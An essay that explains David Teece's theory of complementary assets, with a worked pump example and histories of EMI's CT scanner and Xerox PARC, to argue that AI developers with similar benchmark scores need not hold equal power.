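# Complementary assets and historical cases of technical parity without strategic parity

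## Why equal technology can leave rivals with unequal power

Two companies, or two countries, can have equally good technology and very unequal profits, markets or armies. One reason is that a technology does little on its own. A new drug needs a factory and a sales force, an airliner needs runways and mechanics, and an AI model needs buildings full of computer chips. Economists use the term complementary assets for these and anything else, such as capital, that an innovation needs to be useful at scale. Rivals with equally good technology may have very different amounts of these assets. In 1986 David Teece, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, published a theory of when that difference determines who profits. The question has arisen again with AI, because the leading developers' systems perform about equally well and some observers infer that power over AI will be spread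 among many developers.

### From equal scores to a balance of power

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its developer first trains it, adjusting a very large set of internal numbers until the model does its tasks well, and then runs it to do work, which is called inference. Both take computing capacity, or compute, often measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. After training ends, the model still needs chips for every question it answers and every piece of code it writes. How much work a developer can get from a finished model therefore depends on how many chips the developer can run it on.

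Researchers compare AI models by scoring them on fixed sets of tasks, called benchmarks, or by asking people to vote between two models' answers. In March 2026, the vote-based ratings of the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of one another, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Under the chess-rating formula that inspired the scale, a 25-point lead means winning about 54 of every 100 votes.

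Similar scores had already led some people to a political conclusion. In August 2025 David Sacks, the White House special adviser for AI and crypto, wrote on the social network X that the predictions of one AI racing away from the rest had failed: the leading models were clustering, and their makers kept overtaking one another. Sacks quoted the technology investor Balaji Srinivasan, who expected "a balance of power between various human/AI fusions" because many models from many factions had converged on similar capabilities. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprinted the whole post with approval, and Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) took from it that competing models were "diffusing power". Written out, the inference has four steps:

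1. The best models of several developers get about the same scores.
2. Models with about the same scores are about equally capable at the work that matters.
3. Developers with equally capable models have about equal power.
4. Developers with about equal power hold one another in check, so none of them dominates.

Equal benchmark scores are weaker evidence of equal capability than they seem. Stanford HAI cites a review that found invalid questions in nine widely used benchmarks, at rates from 2% to 42%. The order of the leaders also changes with the test. In mid-November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Nine days later, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked Astra first on a benchmark built around chip design, finance, law and other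 lucrative work.

Better tests could in principle repair that, but they would not fix the inference from equal models to equal power, which assumes that the model is the scarce asset. Among developers who all have good models, the model isn't scarce, but something else may be. Sacks partly conceded this when he allowed that the market might still shrink to a few players once the investment boom ended.

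The AI researcher Beren Millidge makes a more careful case for many centres of power. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Millidge (2026) argues that narrow gaps between competitors, physical limits on adding hardware and diminishing returns to intelligence would let rivals catch up before a self-improving AI could leave them behind. This is a reason to expect rival models to stay close in capability, but it doesn't establish how much power each developer would have during that time.

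Rivals have technical parity when their best designs or models perform about equally well on the tasks measured. They have strategic parity when they are about equally able to get what they want in markets, politics or war despite each other's resistance.

### Copying, standard designs and complementary assets

*Profiting From Technological Innovation* (Teece, 1986) begins with the puzzle of why firms first to market with a new product often earn little from it, while customers, imitators and other firms do well. By 1999 it was the most cited paper ever published in the journal *Research Policy*, according to the *Publications* list on Teece's website. *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation* (Teece, 1987) revised the argument and drew out its implications for nations.

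The chapter lists many companies that innovated first but did not benefit for long. The most famous is EMI, the British company that invented the CAT scanner. Royal Crown, a small American drinks company, was the first to sell cola in a can and the first to sell a diet cola, but it gained no lasting advantage because Coca-Cola and Pepsi followed almost at once. Bowmar introduced the pocket calculator and went out of business. Teece explained such outcomes with three ideas.

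Appropriability is how well an innovator can keep others from copying the innovation. It depends partly on the law, though Teece thought patents much less effective in practice than in theory, because competitors can invent around many of them at modest cost and infringement is hard to prove. It also depends on the kind of knowledge involved. Written knowledge spreads easily, but people can pass on know-how that has never been put into words only if they can demonstrate it. Secrecy works where a firm can sell the product without revealing how it was made. Teece cited the formula for Coca-Cola syrup as an example of knowledge that is easy to protect, and the simplex algorithm, a mathematical method for finding the best allocation of resources, as one that is hard to protect because anyone who reads it can use it.

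A dominant design is the version of a product that becomes standard, after which rivals compete mainly on cost and scale. Before it appears, firms sell very different designs and make them in small numbers on general-purpose machines. The Model T Ford ended that stage for cars and the Douglas DC-3 ended it for airliners. Once a design is dominant, buyers compare prices, volumes rise, and investing in special tooling becomes worthwhile. A pioneer can easily commit to a design too soon. De Havilland put its Comet jet airliner into production with technical and commercial flaws, and the sunk costs and lost reputation kept it from switching to the kind of design that put Boeing first in the market, with Douglas second. Teece took the pattern from earlier work on industrial development and noted that it fits mass markets better than niches, where no one producer gains much from scale.

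Complementary assets differ in how closely they must fit the innovation. Generic assets need no tailoring. Teece's example is a running-shoe factory, in which nearly all the equipment except the moulds for the soles is general-purpose. With specialised assets, the dependence between innovation and asset is one-way, while cospecialised assets and the innovation depend on each other. Mazda's rotary engine needed repair shops equipped for it, and those facilities had little use without the engine. Container shipping needed ships and terminals built around the container. It also relies on trucks, but that relationship is more lopsided because a haulier can go back to flatbeds at low cost.

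These distinctions roughly measure bargaining strength. Winter (2006), in *The Logic of Appropriability*, restates them by asking what each party would earn if it stayed out of the deal. The haulier can refuse the deal because it has other cargo, so it has a stronger bargaining position than the owner of a container terminal, who can't refuse.

### Who profits

When an innovation is hard to copy, the innovator mainly gains time. It can correct a bad first design before imitators arrive, and it can build or buy the assets it lacks without bidding against them. If the assets are generic, it may not need to own any. Universal Oil Products, for example, made its living by developing refining processes for plants that other companies owned. In petrochemicals, an innovator can even keep some control over its licensees, because it can stop supplying the catalysts their plants need, which nobody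 can reproduce by analysing a sample. Teece thought a well-protected innovator faced one serious threat, that someone else already had exclusive control of a specialised asset it needed. He thought this was rarely possible without a government's help. A state can, for instance, close its market to foreign firms, forcing them to license to local ones.

When copying is easy, the outcome depends on whether the industry has settled on a design. Before then, complementary assets matter little because production runs are small and price is not yet the issue. The innovator does best by staying close to users and keeping the design easy to change. Once the design settles, every competent rival can make the product and get generic equipment, so only the specialised assets remain scarce. Pacemaker technology, for example, was easy to imitate, so success depended on who had the easiest access to specialised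 marketing. Teece wrote that a firm with an airtight monopoly over such assets could conceivably take all the profit from somebody else's innovation. These assets are bottlenecks, the scarce parts of a system that everyone needs and few control, so their holders can set terms.

In Winter's account, owners of a complementary asset profit from an innovation when the asset is scarce, not simply because it is necessary. An innovator may need enormous quantities of a complement and lose nothing by it, provided that many sellers offer it at a steady price. But if full use of the innovation would take more of the complement than exists, its price rises, and its owners gain a claim on the returns from an innovation they did nothing to invent.

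Teece's 1987 chapter applied the argument to technical parity, claiming that as a technology gap closes, the basis of competition in an industry shifts to the cospecialised assets. His evidence was a remark by Gordon Moore, then head of the chipmaker Intel. Moore said it was hard to tell which of the world's ten leading semiconductor companies was ahead, so Intel had to come close to the Japanese in manufacturing. One executive's observation about one industry illustrates the claim more than it tests it.

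Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel (2016), in *Appropriability Strategies to Capture Value from Innovation*, condensed the theory into four combinations, lumping specialised and cospecialised assets together:

| | Complements are generic | Complements are specialised |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to copy** | Customers get most of the value (a better mousetrap) | Owners of the assets get the largest share (the TiVo video recorder) |
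| **Hard to copy** | The innovator gets most of the value (chip designers that hire outside factories) | The innovator and the asset owners share it (biotechnology firms and drug companies) |

Equal technology does not always benefit whoever owns the factories. If factories are also plentiful, as in the top left-hand cell, competition pushes prices down and the gains go to buyers.

Winter reads Teece's general conclusion as "it all depends" and finds the value of the analysis in what it depends on. That is fair, but with this many conditions in play, a historian who already knows who won can nearly always find an asset that the loser lacked. The theory can be proved wrong only if someone can say which asset was scarce, and who held it, without looking at the result.

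### Owning the asset or contracting for it

An innovator without the assets it needs can build them, buy them, or contract with another firm for their use. Contracting avoids the up-front investment and lowers the risk, and a small firm may also benefit from its partner's reputation. Contracts work best when the innovation is hard to copy and many suppliers could provide the assets, because the innovator can then easily replace a supplier that fails or demands too much.

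A partnership becomes risky for both sides when it depends on specialised assets. One partner has to invest in equipment that will be nearly worthless if the relationship breaks down, and once it has invested, the other can demand better terms. Economists call this hold-up. Suppliers anticipate it and hesitate to commit. When Apple wanted Canon to help develop its LaserWriter printer using parts from Canon's copiers, Canon agreed only after Apple had contracted to pay for a certain number of copier engines, which moved much of the financial risk to Apple. The innovator also has a reason to exaggerate the value of its invention, and the supplier has a reason to learn the technology from the innovator and go into business for itself. If the supplier already holds the scarce asset, it will then be better placed to compete than the innovator.

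TiVo brought out a digital video recorder in 1999. It had some strong patents, but engineers could easily take the box apart and reproduce it. TiVo sold recorders directly to viewers and also licensed the design to DIRECTV, a satellite broadcaster that made and distributed the recorders to its own subscribers. According to Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel, such partnerships enlarged TiVo's audience but brought in only a fraction of the revenue of direct sales, and they began to break up as the broadcasters found generic suppliers. The broadcasters had the subscribers and could bundle a recorder with the monthly service. TiVo made an occasional profit in later years, partly by suing.

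Ownership avoids much of this. It gives the innovator control of the complement, and also a share of the gains if the innovation raises demand for it. An innovator can get both benefits by buying capacity before announcing its product. But ownership takes time and money, and complete integration is seldom feasible. Teece pointed out that even a personal computer drew on semiconductors, displays, disk drives, networking and keyboards, and that no company could keep pace in all of them.

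When an innovation is easy to copy, Teece advised, the innovator should own an asset if it is specialised and critical, if the firm can afford it, and if competitors are not better placed to get it. A firm short of cash might take a minority stake. There is no point in starting to build an asset that an imitator can build faster and more cheaply. Teece added that innovators who follow this advice will still often lose, because some start so far from the assets they need that no available strategy can save them.

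### Two firms with the same pump

In an invented example, two firms, Ash and Birch, sell identical water pumps. Buyers want 100,000 pumps a year and will pay up to $100 for each. Materials and labour cost $60 a pump. Ash's factory can make 80,000 pumps a year and Birch's can make 10,000, and for now nobody can add capacity.

Together the firms make 90,000 pumps, fewer than buyers want, so the price stays at $100 and each pump earns $40. Ash earns $3.2 million a year and Birch earns $400,000, though nothing in the pumps themselves explains the difference.

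Now suppose that general-purpose factories will make the pump for any firm that pays a $5 fee per pump on top of the $60. Either firm can then serve the whole market, so neither can hold the price above $65 for long. Each pump from a firm's own factory now earns $5, the amount saved by not renting, and pumps from rented factories earn nothing. Ash's profit falls to $400,000 and Birch's to $50,000. Buyers, who used to pay the most they were willing to, are better off by $35 a pump, or $3.5 million in all. Ash still earns more than Birch, but Birch can now sell more pumps than its own factory can make.

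| | Ash earns | Birch earns | Buyers gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra capacity | $3,200,000 | $400,000 | $0 |
| Capacity for rent at $5 a pump | $400,000 | $50,000 | $3,500,000 |

If instead neither firm has a factory and a landlord owns the only ones, with room for 90,000 pumps, the landlord can let Ash and Birch bid against each other until the rent reaches almost $40 a pump. The landlord then collects nearly all of the $3.6 million. If Ash alone held the design, under a patent that nobody could get round, the landlord would need Ash as much as Ash needed the landlord, and they would have to split the money somehow. An even split would give Ash $1.8 million. The landlord is stronger when the two pumps are equally good, because technical parity among inventors weakens all of them against the owner of a bottleneck.

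The example leaves out how long the shortage lasts, which matters a great deal in practice. Immunex, an American biotechnology company, launched the arthritis drug Enbrel in 1998 and was selling $750 million of it a year by 2001. It had not expected such demand and had not built the plants to meet it. Johnson & Johnson introduced a rival drug, Remicade, whose sales later passed Enbrel's, and Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel attribute Immunex's loss of its lead to the missing capacity. Remicade was a different medicine, so the comparison is less exact than the one between two identical pumps. Still, drug plants are slow to build, and a shortage of only a few years can give a rival enough time to take the market.

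### Profit, control, national strength and military strength

Teece's theory explains profit, which is only one form of power. Another is control over a market, the ability to decide what rivals can sell and on what terms. A company can have one without the other. IBM, for example, made money from its personal computer even as it lost control of the design. Companies may also give up profit for years to gain control, by selling below cost until competitors leave.

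The theory also had a narrow subject. In *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy* (2018), Teece described his 1986 paper as a study of a single, self-contained product innovation that was already commercially viable. He classed AI as an enabling technology, one that keeps improving and makes other inventions easier across a range of uses. He wrote that the pioneers of such technologies typically capture only a tiny fraction of the value. If that holds for AI, a developer's income will be a poor measure of how much its models change the strength of the companies and countries that use them.

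Teece extended his argument from firms to nations in the 1987 chapter. RCA was mainly responsible for developing colour television, but American manufacturers did not get the largest share of the profits, because RCA and its American licensees could not compete at making the sets. Teece concluded from this and similar cases that the United States could not prosper for long by designing products for the world while Japan, Korea, Taiwan and Mexico made them. He argued that an inventive nation also had to maintain its complementary assets, unless it had ironclad protection against copying.

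A nation's interest, however, differs from the combined interests of its firms. Teece thought that when an American multinational moved its manufacturing to subsidiaries abroad, its shareholders and managers probably did as well as before or better, while American workers lost. Governments, unlike companies, can also shut foreign innovators out of the domestic market, leaving licensing to local firms as the only way to earn anything there. A government whose country is the cheapest place in the world to make the product can bargain for a share of worldwide profits, but one that has only its own customers to offer can redistribute no more than the profit on sales to them.

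The theory fits military strength least well. A government at war doesn't have to bargain with a factory's owner, because it can requisition the factory. Patents don't restrain an enemy, so only secrecy and know-how protect a weapon from copying. Armies also have no counterpart to the buyers who gained when pump-making capacity became cheap, because two armies with the same access to cheap factories would both grow, and neither would gain on the other. The arithmetic of Ash and Birch does carry over. Two states with the same tank design have very unequal armies if one can build, fuel and crew eight tanks for every one the other can.

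## The EMI brain scanner

Teece's leading example was EMI, a British company that sold records, films and electronics. EMI invented the CT (or CAT) scanner, led the market for several years and then left the business. An ordinary X-ray shows the organs and bones in the beam's path on top of one another. A CT scanner sends X-rays through the body from many angles, and a computer uses them to calculate the tissue's density at each point in a thin slice. The scanner let doctors find a brain tumour without exploratory surgery or a painful injection of air.

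### From a lathe to the hospital

Godfrey Hounsfield joined EMI in 1949 and led the design of Britain's first all-transistor general-purpose computer. In late 1967 he showed by hand calculation that he could recover the numbers in a three-by-three grid from their sums along rows, columns and diagonals. An X-ray beam measures such a sum, the total density along its path, so with enough beams a computer could fill in a much finer grid. His first test rig used parts from a lathe and took nine days to scan one object (Schulz, Stein and Pelc, *How CT happened*, 2021).

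Most radiologists discouraged Hounsfield. Their field had spent 75 years making X-ray pictures sharper, and his were coarser and would cost far more. Siemens, the German electrical company, had started on the same idea in 1967 and dropped it, because its scientists wanted the sharpness of ordinary X-rays and no computer of the time could handle the calculations.

The first scan of a living patient took place at Atkinson Morley Hospital in Wimbledon on 1 October 1971, the date given by Schulz and colleagues. The Science Museum Group's catalogue entry, *EMI CT Brain Scanner*, also gives 1971. Mitchell (1991), in *Playing leap-frog with Elephants*, dates the first hospital scanner to 1972, but that was when EMI showed its results to the public. American hospitals began ordering scanners in 1972, and at a trade show that December each buyer paid a non-refundable deposit of $100,000. The Mayo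 Clinic in Minnesota scanned the first American patient on 18 June 1973. A scanner then cost $350,000 to $400,000 in the United States. In Britain, a regional health authority paid about £125,000 for one hospital's scanner and £158,000 for another's, according to Hansard (1977), the record of Parliament.

According to a popular story, the Beatles, who recorded for EMI, paid for the scanner's development. The historian of radiology Adrian Thomas, in AuntMinnieEurope's *40 years of CT* (2012), calls this an urban legend with no evidence behind it. *Harmonizing Innovation* (Daniel, Holland and Biswas, 2025) still argues that success in music gave EMI the financial stability for the research. The sums support Thomas. The work up to the first patient cost £69,000, and the British health department paid part of it. In the year to June 1970, EMI's electronics business alone earned £3.3 million before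 interest and tax, according to the accounts in Bartlett's *EMI and the CT Scanner (A)* (1983). The research did not depend on the Beatles, since these earnings were nearly fifty times its cost. Profits from music may have helped with the £6 million that EMI next considered spending on factories, because music brought in about two-thirds of the company's profits in a normal year.

### What EMI lacked

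In early 1972 EMI's managers disagreed about whether to make the scanner, and the opponents anticipated Teece's argument by fourteen years. In Bartlett's account, they pointed out that medical products made up less than 0.5% of EMI's sales. The company's electronics factories built small numbers of specialised defence products on government contracts that covered their costs. EMI also had little working knowledge of the North American medical market, where most of the buyers would be.

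John Powell, the technical director, led the other side. He expected patents and the expertise of Hounsfield's team to give EMI three or four years to establish itself. He rejected licensing as "selling our birthright", and he thought the big X-ray companies might hold the scanner back to protect their existing sales. When managers forecast that EMI would sell five scanners in the first year, he sent them back twice to revise the figure, until they raised it to 50. Under his plan, outside suppliers would account for 75% to 80% of the manufacturing cost, which made the business cheap to enter for EMI and probably for its imitators.

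Five companies dominated the X-ray market. According to Bartlett, Siemens led with 22% of world sales, while General Electric (GE) had 15% of world sales and about 30% of the American market. Tilly and Handel (1998), in *The Diagnostic Imaging Equipment Industry*, rank GE first among makers of all imaging equipment in 1974, with 22.5% compared with Siemens's 10%. Both companies already had staff who sold to radiologists and repaired their machines.

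A scanner maker needed sales and service staff more than most manufacturers do. Mitchell explains that hospital staff had to learn how to use the machine, and manufacturers had to learn from them how to correct the design. Much of this information passed through the sales and service staff. Independent repair firms did not yet know enough to service the machines well, and a broken scanner was expensive to leave idle. GE had the largest direct sales network for radiology in the United States, and some hospitals bought most of their equipment from it.

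### What EMI built

EMI did try to acquire these assets. By the end of 1974 it had its own American sales and service operation, though with only five people. It began hiring American engineers in 1975. In 1976 it enlarged the sales and service staff and, late in the year, opened an assembly plant near Chicago. By 1977 it was spending about $10 million a year on research and development for medical equipment. Prospect's *Scanner in the works* (2004) argues that EMI should have looked for a strong American partner instead, and reports that the directors seem never to have approved the decision to manufacture in the United States.

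In continental Europe and Japan, EMI relied on X-ray companies to sell the scanner, and it licensed its Japanese distributor, Toshiba, to manufacture it. By early 1978 Toshiba was developing its own model from the licensed design. The arrangement got EMI into Japanese hospitals without a sales force, but through it Toshiba, a future competitor, learned how to make scanners.

In the United States, EMI had the market to itself for about a year. Mitchell's figures show what happened next:

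| | US sales of CT scanners | EMI's share | Technicare's share | GE's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | $7 million | 100% | – | – |
| 1974 | $20 million | 98% | – | – |
| 1975 | $80 million | 71% | 11% | 1% |
| 1976 | $160 million | 37% | 46% | 3% |
| 1977 | $360 million | 41% | 20% | 17% |

Technicare, an American maker of nuclear imaging equipment, took the lead in 1976 with a whole-body scanner. EMI's backlog of orders had grown to more than a year, and its Chicago plant was not ready until late 1976. EMI regained the lead in 1977 with a new body scanner and a larger sales force, but its market share rose by only four points, while Technicare's fell by 26, partly because of its own manufacturing problems. In 1978 Technicare moved ahead again and GE drew level with EMI.

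Technicare, rather than one of the X-ray giants, was the first company to overtake EMI. It knew how to sell to hospitals but, like EMI, had trouble winning over the X-ray companies' established customers.

### A slower machine

GE's sales network achieved little until GE had a good scanner to sell. In 1975 the company licensed a head scanner from Neuroscan, a Californian start-up. GE's share of the American market was 1% that year and 3% the next, then reached 17% in 1977, after GE introduced its own design.

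EMI's scanners moved the X-ray tube and detectors across the patient in a straight line, stopped, turned them through a small angle and started again. In 1974 Rowland Redington, a physicist at GE, persuaded the company to try a fan-shaped beam wide enough to cover the patient, so that the tube and detectors could rotate without stopping. Edelheit and Robb recall in *Rowland Wells Redington* that neither the detectors nor the mathematics for this existed yet. The change cut the time for a body scan from about 20 seconds to about five, which reduced the blur caused by moving organs.

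GE's first body scanner, the 7800, had a serious flaw. As the machine turned, a small error in one detector traced out a circle, so false rings appeared across the image. Hospitals also nearly always ran it at 9.6 seconds per scan, according to *Development of the EMI 7070 and Beyond*, an account by JIRA, a company founded by EMI's former engineers in Illinois. EMI's British managers believed their own sharper images would matter more than GE's speed, but their American engineers disagreed. GE largely eliminated the rings with better detectors and software in its next model, the 8800, introduced in 1977 and first installed in 1979.

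EMI had lost technical parity in body scanning by about 1978, the year it lost the American lead for good. A hospital that chose GE over EMI then may simply have chosen the better machine, so complementary assets are not needed to explain the choice.

EMI then caught up. In March 1979 it installed the first 7070, a scanner designed by its Illinois engineers that took three seconds per scan. JIRA describes it as faster and more accurate than GE's 8800. The engineers had reason to favor their own scanner, but hospitals ordered more than 80 within a year. Before EMI could benefit, it ran short of money and merged in 1979 with Thorn, a British maker of consumer products that did not want a medical business. Thorn EMI sold the scanner operations on 30 April 1980, most of them to GE, and tried to persuade hospitals to cancel their orders. Most of those with binding orders insisted on delivery,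 and 43 of the scanners were eventually shipped.

### Regulation, patents and management

The United States accounted for two-thirds of world scanner sales, so American regulation hurt every manufacturer. Hospitals needed a government certificate before making large purchases, some states had stopped scanner purchases altogether, and in 1978 the federal government issued guidelines specifically for CT. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment counted about 480 new scanners in American hospitals and clinics in 1977 and only 270 in 1978. According to Schulz and colleagues, GE and Siemens gained market share in the slump while many smaller companies left. Regulation can explain why the business became unprofitable for EMI, but not why GE and Siemens survived the slump. They could rely on their large X-ray businesses, while EMI had little else to sell to radiologists.

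EMI's patents did not give it the time that Powell had counted on. Competitors began selling scanners in 1974, and most of them ignored the patents, hoping that courts would invalidate them or that EMI would settle. EMI sued several of them in the late 1970s. Thorn EMI kept the patents when it sold the business and eventually licensed them to every manufacturer for many tens of millions of pounds, but the money came too late to save the business.

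Management failures also delayed EMI. JIRA reports that the British managers refused to tell the American engineers how the company's software reconstructed an image, until one of the Americans worked it out from the software in late 1976. EMI then paid for two competing designs, the 7070 in Illinois and the Topaz in England. A review in 1978 nearly closed the 7070 project and led to a redesign that delayed it by nine months. Prospect adds that the medical business had no full-time head for a while, when EMI was buying Blackpool Tower and a chain of restaurants. Counting good management as a complementary asset would make the theory fit almost any business failure.

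### The same design in other hands

EMI's history alone cannot separate these causes, but the other manufacturers provide a comparison. Schulz and colleagues list twenty companies that entered the CT business in its first decade. Eight already had a medical imaging business, and at least seven of those were still selling scanners in 1986. The other twelve came from outside medicine, from the drug industry or from nuclear medicine. By 1987 only Imatron, which made a specialised heart scanner, was left of those twelve.

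Money alone does not account for the difference. Pfizer failed in CT despite the profits of its drug business, and so did Technicare, even after Johnson & Johnson bought it in 1978. This comparison is better evidence for Teece than EMI's story, because it groups the companies by what they owned before they entered the market rather than by what the losers turned out to lack. However, the imaging companies also had more experience designing such equipment, so their survival was not necessarily due to sales and service. Tilly and Handel describe a similar pattern across medical imaging. Universities and small companies usually developed the new kinds of machine, and large manufacturers then used both their sales networks and their own engineers to enter the market, which they often dominated.

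The 7070 had two later owners. OmniMedical, a small American company, bought the leftover parts and sold only a few more scanners. Toshiba, which had made X-ray equipment since early in the century, hired EMI's former engineers to develop the same basic design into a new model, and more than 400 hospitals and clinics installed it. Toshiba's version was faster and came later, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that the design was good enough to succeed with a manufacturer that already had hospital customers and the money to keep going.

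Complementary assets explain the end of EMI's scanner business better than they explain the loss of its lead. A shortage of factory capacity helped Technicare overtake EMI in 1976, but by 1978 EMI was also losing to a faster machine. In 1979, EMI again had a scanner at least as good as GE's, but GE could offer heavy discounts and already supplied X-ray equipment to many of the hospitals EMI wanted as customers. EMI could not afford to compete for long on those terms, though it might have been in a stronger position if it had not caused a nine-month delay to its 7070 scanner.

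## Xerox PARC and the personal computer

EMI had a good scanner but few hospital customers and too little money. Xerox, the American copier company, had many customers, ample money, factories, technicians and a large sales force when its researchers built an early personal computer in 1973. But these complementary assets suited leased copiers, and other companies came to lead the personal computer business.

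### How Xerox made its money

In 1959 Haloid, a small company that soon renamed itself Xerox, introduced the Model 914 copier. It made good copies on plain paper but cost about $2,000 to build, when a typical office copying machine sold for $300. Kodak, General Electric and IBM had declined to market it. IBM's consultants assumed customers would have to buy the machine outright and concluded it had no future in offices.

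*The role of the business model in capturing value from innovation* (Chesbrough and Rosenbloom, 2002) describes how Haloid got round the problem. It leased the copier for $95 a month, with service and the first 2,000 copies included, and charged four cents for each further copy. Users turned out to make about 2,000 copies a day. Over 20 working days, such a machine would bring in about $1,600, so it would cover its manufacturing cost in less than two months. By 1972 the company's annual revenue had grown from $30 million to $2.5 billion.

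Xerox built its organisation around copiers. It had its own sales staff, who called on large companies and governments, and its own technicians, who kept the machines running, and it made most of its products itself. It earned a little on equipment and much more on service and supplies such as toner, so it favoured fast machines that made many copies. In Teece's terms, Xerox's money was a generic asset, because it could have paid for almost anything, while its sales force and technicians were specialised assets.

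### What the researchers built

Peter McColough, who became chief executive in 1968, wanted to take Xerox into computing. In 1969 he bought a computer maker, Scientific Data Systems. *The Lab Magicians* (Rao, 2013) puts the price at $920 million in shares. The business collapsed, and Xerox closed it in 1975. McColough's other venture, the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), opened in California in 1970 and did far better.

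IEEE Spectrum's *Xerox Parc’s Engineers on How They Invented the Future* (1985) collected the researchers' accounts. Their personal computer, the Alto, first ran in April 1973. Most computer users then shared a large machine through terminals, but each Alto served one person. Its software controlled every dot on the screen, so a document could appear with the typefaces and pictures it would have on paper. Users worked in overlapping windows and pointed with a mouse, which Xerox had licensed from another Californian laboratory.

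PARC also connected the Altos through a network called Ethernet. A computer waited until the shared cable was quiet before sending a message. If two messages collided, each machine waited a random interval and tried again. The network also carried documents to a laser printer, which the physicist Gary Starkweather had developed from a copier. A copier projects the image of a paper original onto a light-sensitive drum. Starkweather instead used a laser to draw a page from the computer on the drum.

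About 200 Altos were in daily use by the end of 1976, and Xerox eventually built more than a thousand, according to *The Xerox Star* (1989), a retrospective by designers of the Alto's successor. Each Alto cost about $18,000 at first and $12,000 in larger production runs, according to Rao. PARC proposed a mass-produced version, the Alto III, and Xerox turned it down on 18 August 1976.

### The Star

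A separate development department turned PARC's ideas into the Star, a workstation for office staff that Xerox introduced in April 1981. Users opened a document by pointing at its icon and printed it by copying it to a printer icon. The trade press praised the machine, but it cost about $16,500, and Xerox had designed it to work on a network. With the network equipment and a shared printer, a system for three users cost more than $100,000.

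Sales disappointed Xerox from the start. Rao counts 30,000 Stars sold, compared with millions of IBM's plainer personal computer, which came out four months after the Star for about $5,000. In February 1984 Xerox cut the price of one model from $15,055 to $9,995. The Wall Street Journal's *Xerox Corp. Unveils 2 Star System Models; Cuts Price on Another* (1984) noted that Xerox officials had admitted doing a "lousy job" of marketing computers.

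Xerox sold the Star much as it sold copiers. Its sales staff offered large corporations a complete system with Xerox's own service, and customers could not add other companies' equipment or software. According to Salon's (1999) summary of *Dealers of Lightning*, Michael Hiltzik's history of PARC, teaching most of these staff to sell personal computers would have involved great expense and upheaval. Their contacts were also of limited use because, as Rao points out, the office managers who ordered copiers did not usually buy computers, which specialist staff handled. Xerox's executives also wondered how the company would keep getting paid for a machine that made no copies.

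The Star had faults that no sales force could have fixed. Its designers concede that it was slow, that outsiders could not write programs for it, and that it initially had no spreadsheet, the kind of program that did much to bring personal computers into business. They also admit that they paid too little attention to the cheap computers other companies were selling. Apple, which had no copier business to consider, made a similar mistake with the Lisa, a closed machine that it replaced with the cheaper and more open Macintosh.

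Xerox did sell a cheap, conventional computer, the 820, from June 1981. Carleton University's *Xerox 820* gives its price as $2,495 and records complaints that it was slow and unoriginal. It also missed its sales targets. In 1981, Xerox had one computer with PARC's ideas and a cheap one without them. The machines themselves could explain the poor sales of both, so those sales are weak evidence about Xerox's sales force and factories. Xerox's use of the same assets to sell a different invention is more informative.

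### The laser printer

Xerox nearly passed up the laser printer too. In 1972 the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory invited bids for five of them. Xerox refused to bid, because it might have lost $150,000 over the life of the contract if the printers broke down as often as copiers. Two years later a committee at headquarters was leaning towards a rival technology. Jack Goldman, the head of research, flew two vice-presidents to California that night to see Starkweather's printer, and the committee chose the laser. Xerox then insisted on building the printer from a new series of copiers, which delayed its release until 1977. PARC researchers had been fitting lasers to used copiers since 1974, and several dozen of these converted machines were already in use inside Xerox and at universities.

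Once the printer was on the market, Xerox was well equipped to profit from it. The machine was largely a copier with a laser added, so Xerox already knew how to make and repair it. The model 9700 printed 120 pages a minute, and banks, utilities and credit card companies used it for bills and statements. Xerox's sales staff already visited large organisations like these, which printed a great many pages. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom judge that the methods Xerox had developed for fast copiers worked very well for the printer.

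Xerox's 9700 laser printer routinely brought in more than $1 billion a year, according to the printing trade publication WhatTheyThink. The Computer History Museum's *Laser Printers* notes that IBM and Canon soon had competing printers, so this income did not depend on Xerox being the only company that could make one. In 1985, IEEE Spectrum wrote that profits from the laser printer had repaid Xerox's investment in PARC's first decade "with interest".

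### Thirty-five companies that left

Some PARC researchers grew impatient and took their technology elsewhere. Henry Chesbrough, then at Harvard Business School, traced 35 companies that began this way between 1979 and 1998. He included a company if a Xerox laboratory had worked on the technology for at least a year, at least one Xerox researcher had left with it, and the new company was legally separate. He left out technology that went to existing firms because its effect on those firms' results would have been hard to isolate. The list is nearly complete, so it is better evidence than a collection of famous successes.

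Chesbrough (2003), in *The governance and performance of Xerox's technology spin-off companies*, found that the larger Xerox's initial share of a spin-off, the worse the spin-off later did. He attributed this to how Xerox managed the companies, not to its ownership as such. Spin-offs did better financially when venture capitalists held more of the board seats, and worse when the chief executive came from Xerox. In interviews, he found that companies under Xerox's management looked for markets close to Xerox's own business, while those under outside investors looked for markets further from it. A spin-off that stayed close to Xerox could use Xerox's assets, but the coordination this required could hinder experiments.

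These are correlations among 35 companies, and other explanations are possible. Venture capitalists may have picked the ventures that already looked most promising and left Xerox with larger stakes in the others. The list also contains only technology that left the company, so it omits the laser printer, which benefited most from Xerox's assets. The study therefore cannot measure what those assets were worth to PARC's work as a whole.

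Chesbrough and Rosenbloom studied six of the 35 in detail, focusing on the business model, a company's account of who will pay for a technology, for what, and which complementary assets the company will need to deliver it. They argue that Xerox's managers learned one way of making money from their success with copiers, judged every new venture by it, and overlooked possibilities that did not fit.

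| Spin-off | Product | Route to customers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3Com (1979) | Ethernet cards for personal computers | Independent resellers | Worth about $17 billion in June 2000 |
| Metaphor (1982) | Database software sold with its own hardware | Its own sales force | Sold to IBM in 1991 for less than investors had put in |
| Adobe (1983) | Software for printing text and pictures | Licences to makers of computers and printers | Worth over $15 billion in June 2000 |
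| SynOptics (1985) | Faster networks over wiring already in place | Independent resellers | Succeeded |
| Documentum (1990) | Software for managing documents | Xerox's sales force, later its own as well | Worth $323 million after its first day of trading in 1996 |
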